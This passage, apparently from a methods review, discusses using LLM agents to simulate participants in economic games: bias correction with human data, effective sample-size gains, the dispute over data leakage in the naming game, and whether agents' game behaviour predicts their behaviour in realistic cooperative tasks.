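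The number λ sets how much weight the predictions get. Suppose 50 people give 4.9 tokens on average, and the agents predict an average of 5.8 for those 50 but 5.5 for a much larger group drawn from the same population. The 50 people seem slightly more generous than average. With λ = 1, the corrected estimate is 4.9 − (5.8 − 5.5) = 4.6 tokens. If every prediction were 2 tokens higher, the estimate would be the same, because a constant error cancels in the subtraction.

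Adding simulated answers to human ones has so far increased the effective sample size only modestly. In one study, combining 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas with 100,000 simulated ones was equivalent to adding at most 1,275 human decisions. In another, which used 100 human answers from each of two social surveys, the gain was up to 14%. In the simplest case, with a very large simulated sample, the method multiplies the effective number of people by 1 / (1 − r²), where r is the correlation between people's answers and the predictions for those same people. A correlation of 0.35 increases the effective number by about 14%, and doubling it requires a correlation of 0.71.

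The correlation of 0.915 in the leader experiment compares averages across conditions, so it is not this r. Within a condition, the agents gave almost identical answers and so could not predict which people would give more. The method would therefore barely improve the human estimate for that condition. To be useful, agents would need information that helps predict how much each participant gives, such as that person's earlier answers in a table of conditional contributions.

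### Agents studied in their own right

A researcher may also want to know how agents treat one another, whether or not they resemble people. Cera Palatsi and colleagues note that language models increasingly make decisions in medicine, law and education. If such agents share resources or work, it matters whether they contribute when others do. An agent that cooperates more reliably than people do may be preferable to one that imitates people well.

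Recall matters less for this question, since an agent that contributes because its training text describes cooperation still contributes. This distinction arose in a dispute over the naming game, in which random pairs of agents each choose a word and earn a reward if the words match. Flint Ashery and co-authors had found that populations of agents settle on a shared word without central coordination. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the models might recognise the game and reproduce its known outcome. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answered that researchers can still study how conventions form among agents despite possible contamination, and that the results differ between models.

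Observing agents is enough to show whether they converge, but if the claim is that they would invent a convention without having read about one, recall is a serious alternative explanation.

Recall becomes a problem again when researchers use a game to predict what agents do at work. A model may recognise a public goods game and play it as textbooks describe, then behave differently when the shared pot is a computing budget and the task isn't described as a game. Instructions can also change how a model behaves. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) notes that language models, like people, tend to reject low offers in the ultimatum game unless their instructions tell them to act as purely rational maximisers. A company might well give its purchasing agent such an instruction.

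The relevant test is therefore whether the same model, with the same instructions, behaves similarly in the game and in a realistic task with equivalent payoffs. Researchers could have several models play the leader game, then give them a shared software project in which one agent visibly does its part first. If the models that follow the leader most closely in the game also do so in the project, the game is a useful predictor. Wang and colleagues don't name the model that played the followers, so their results can't be used in this way yet.
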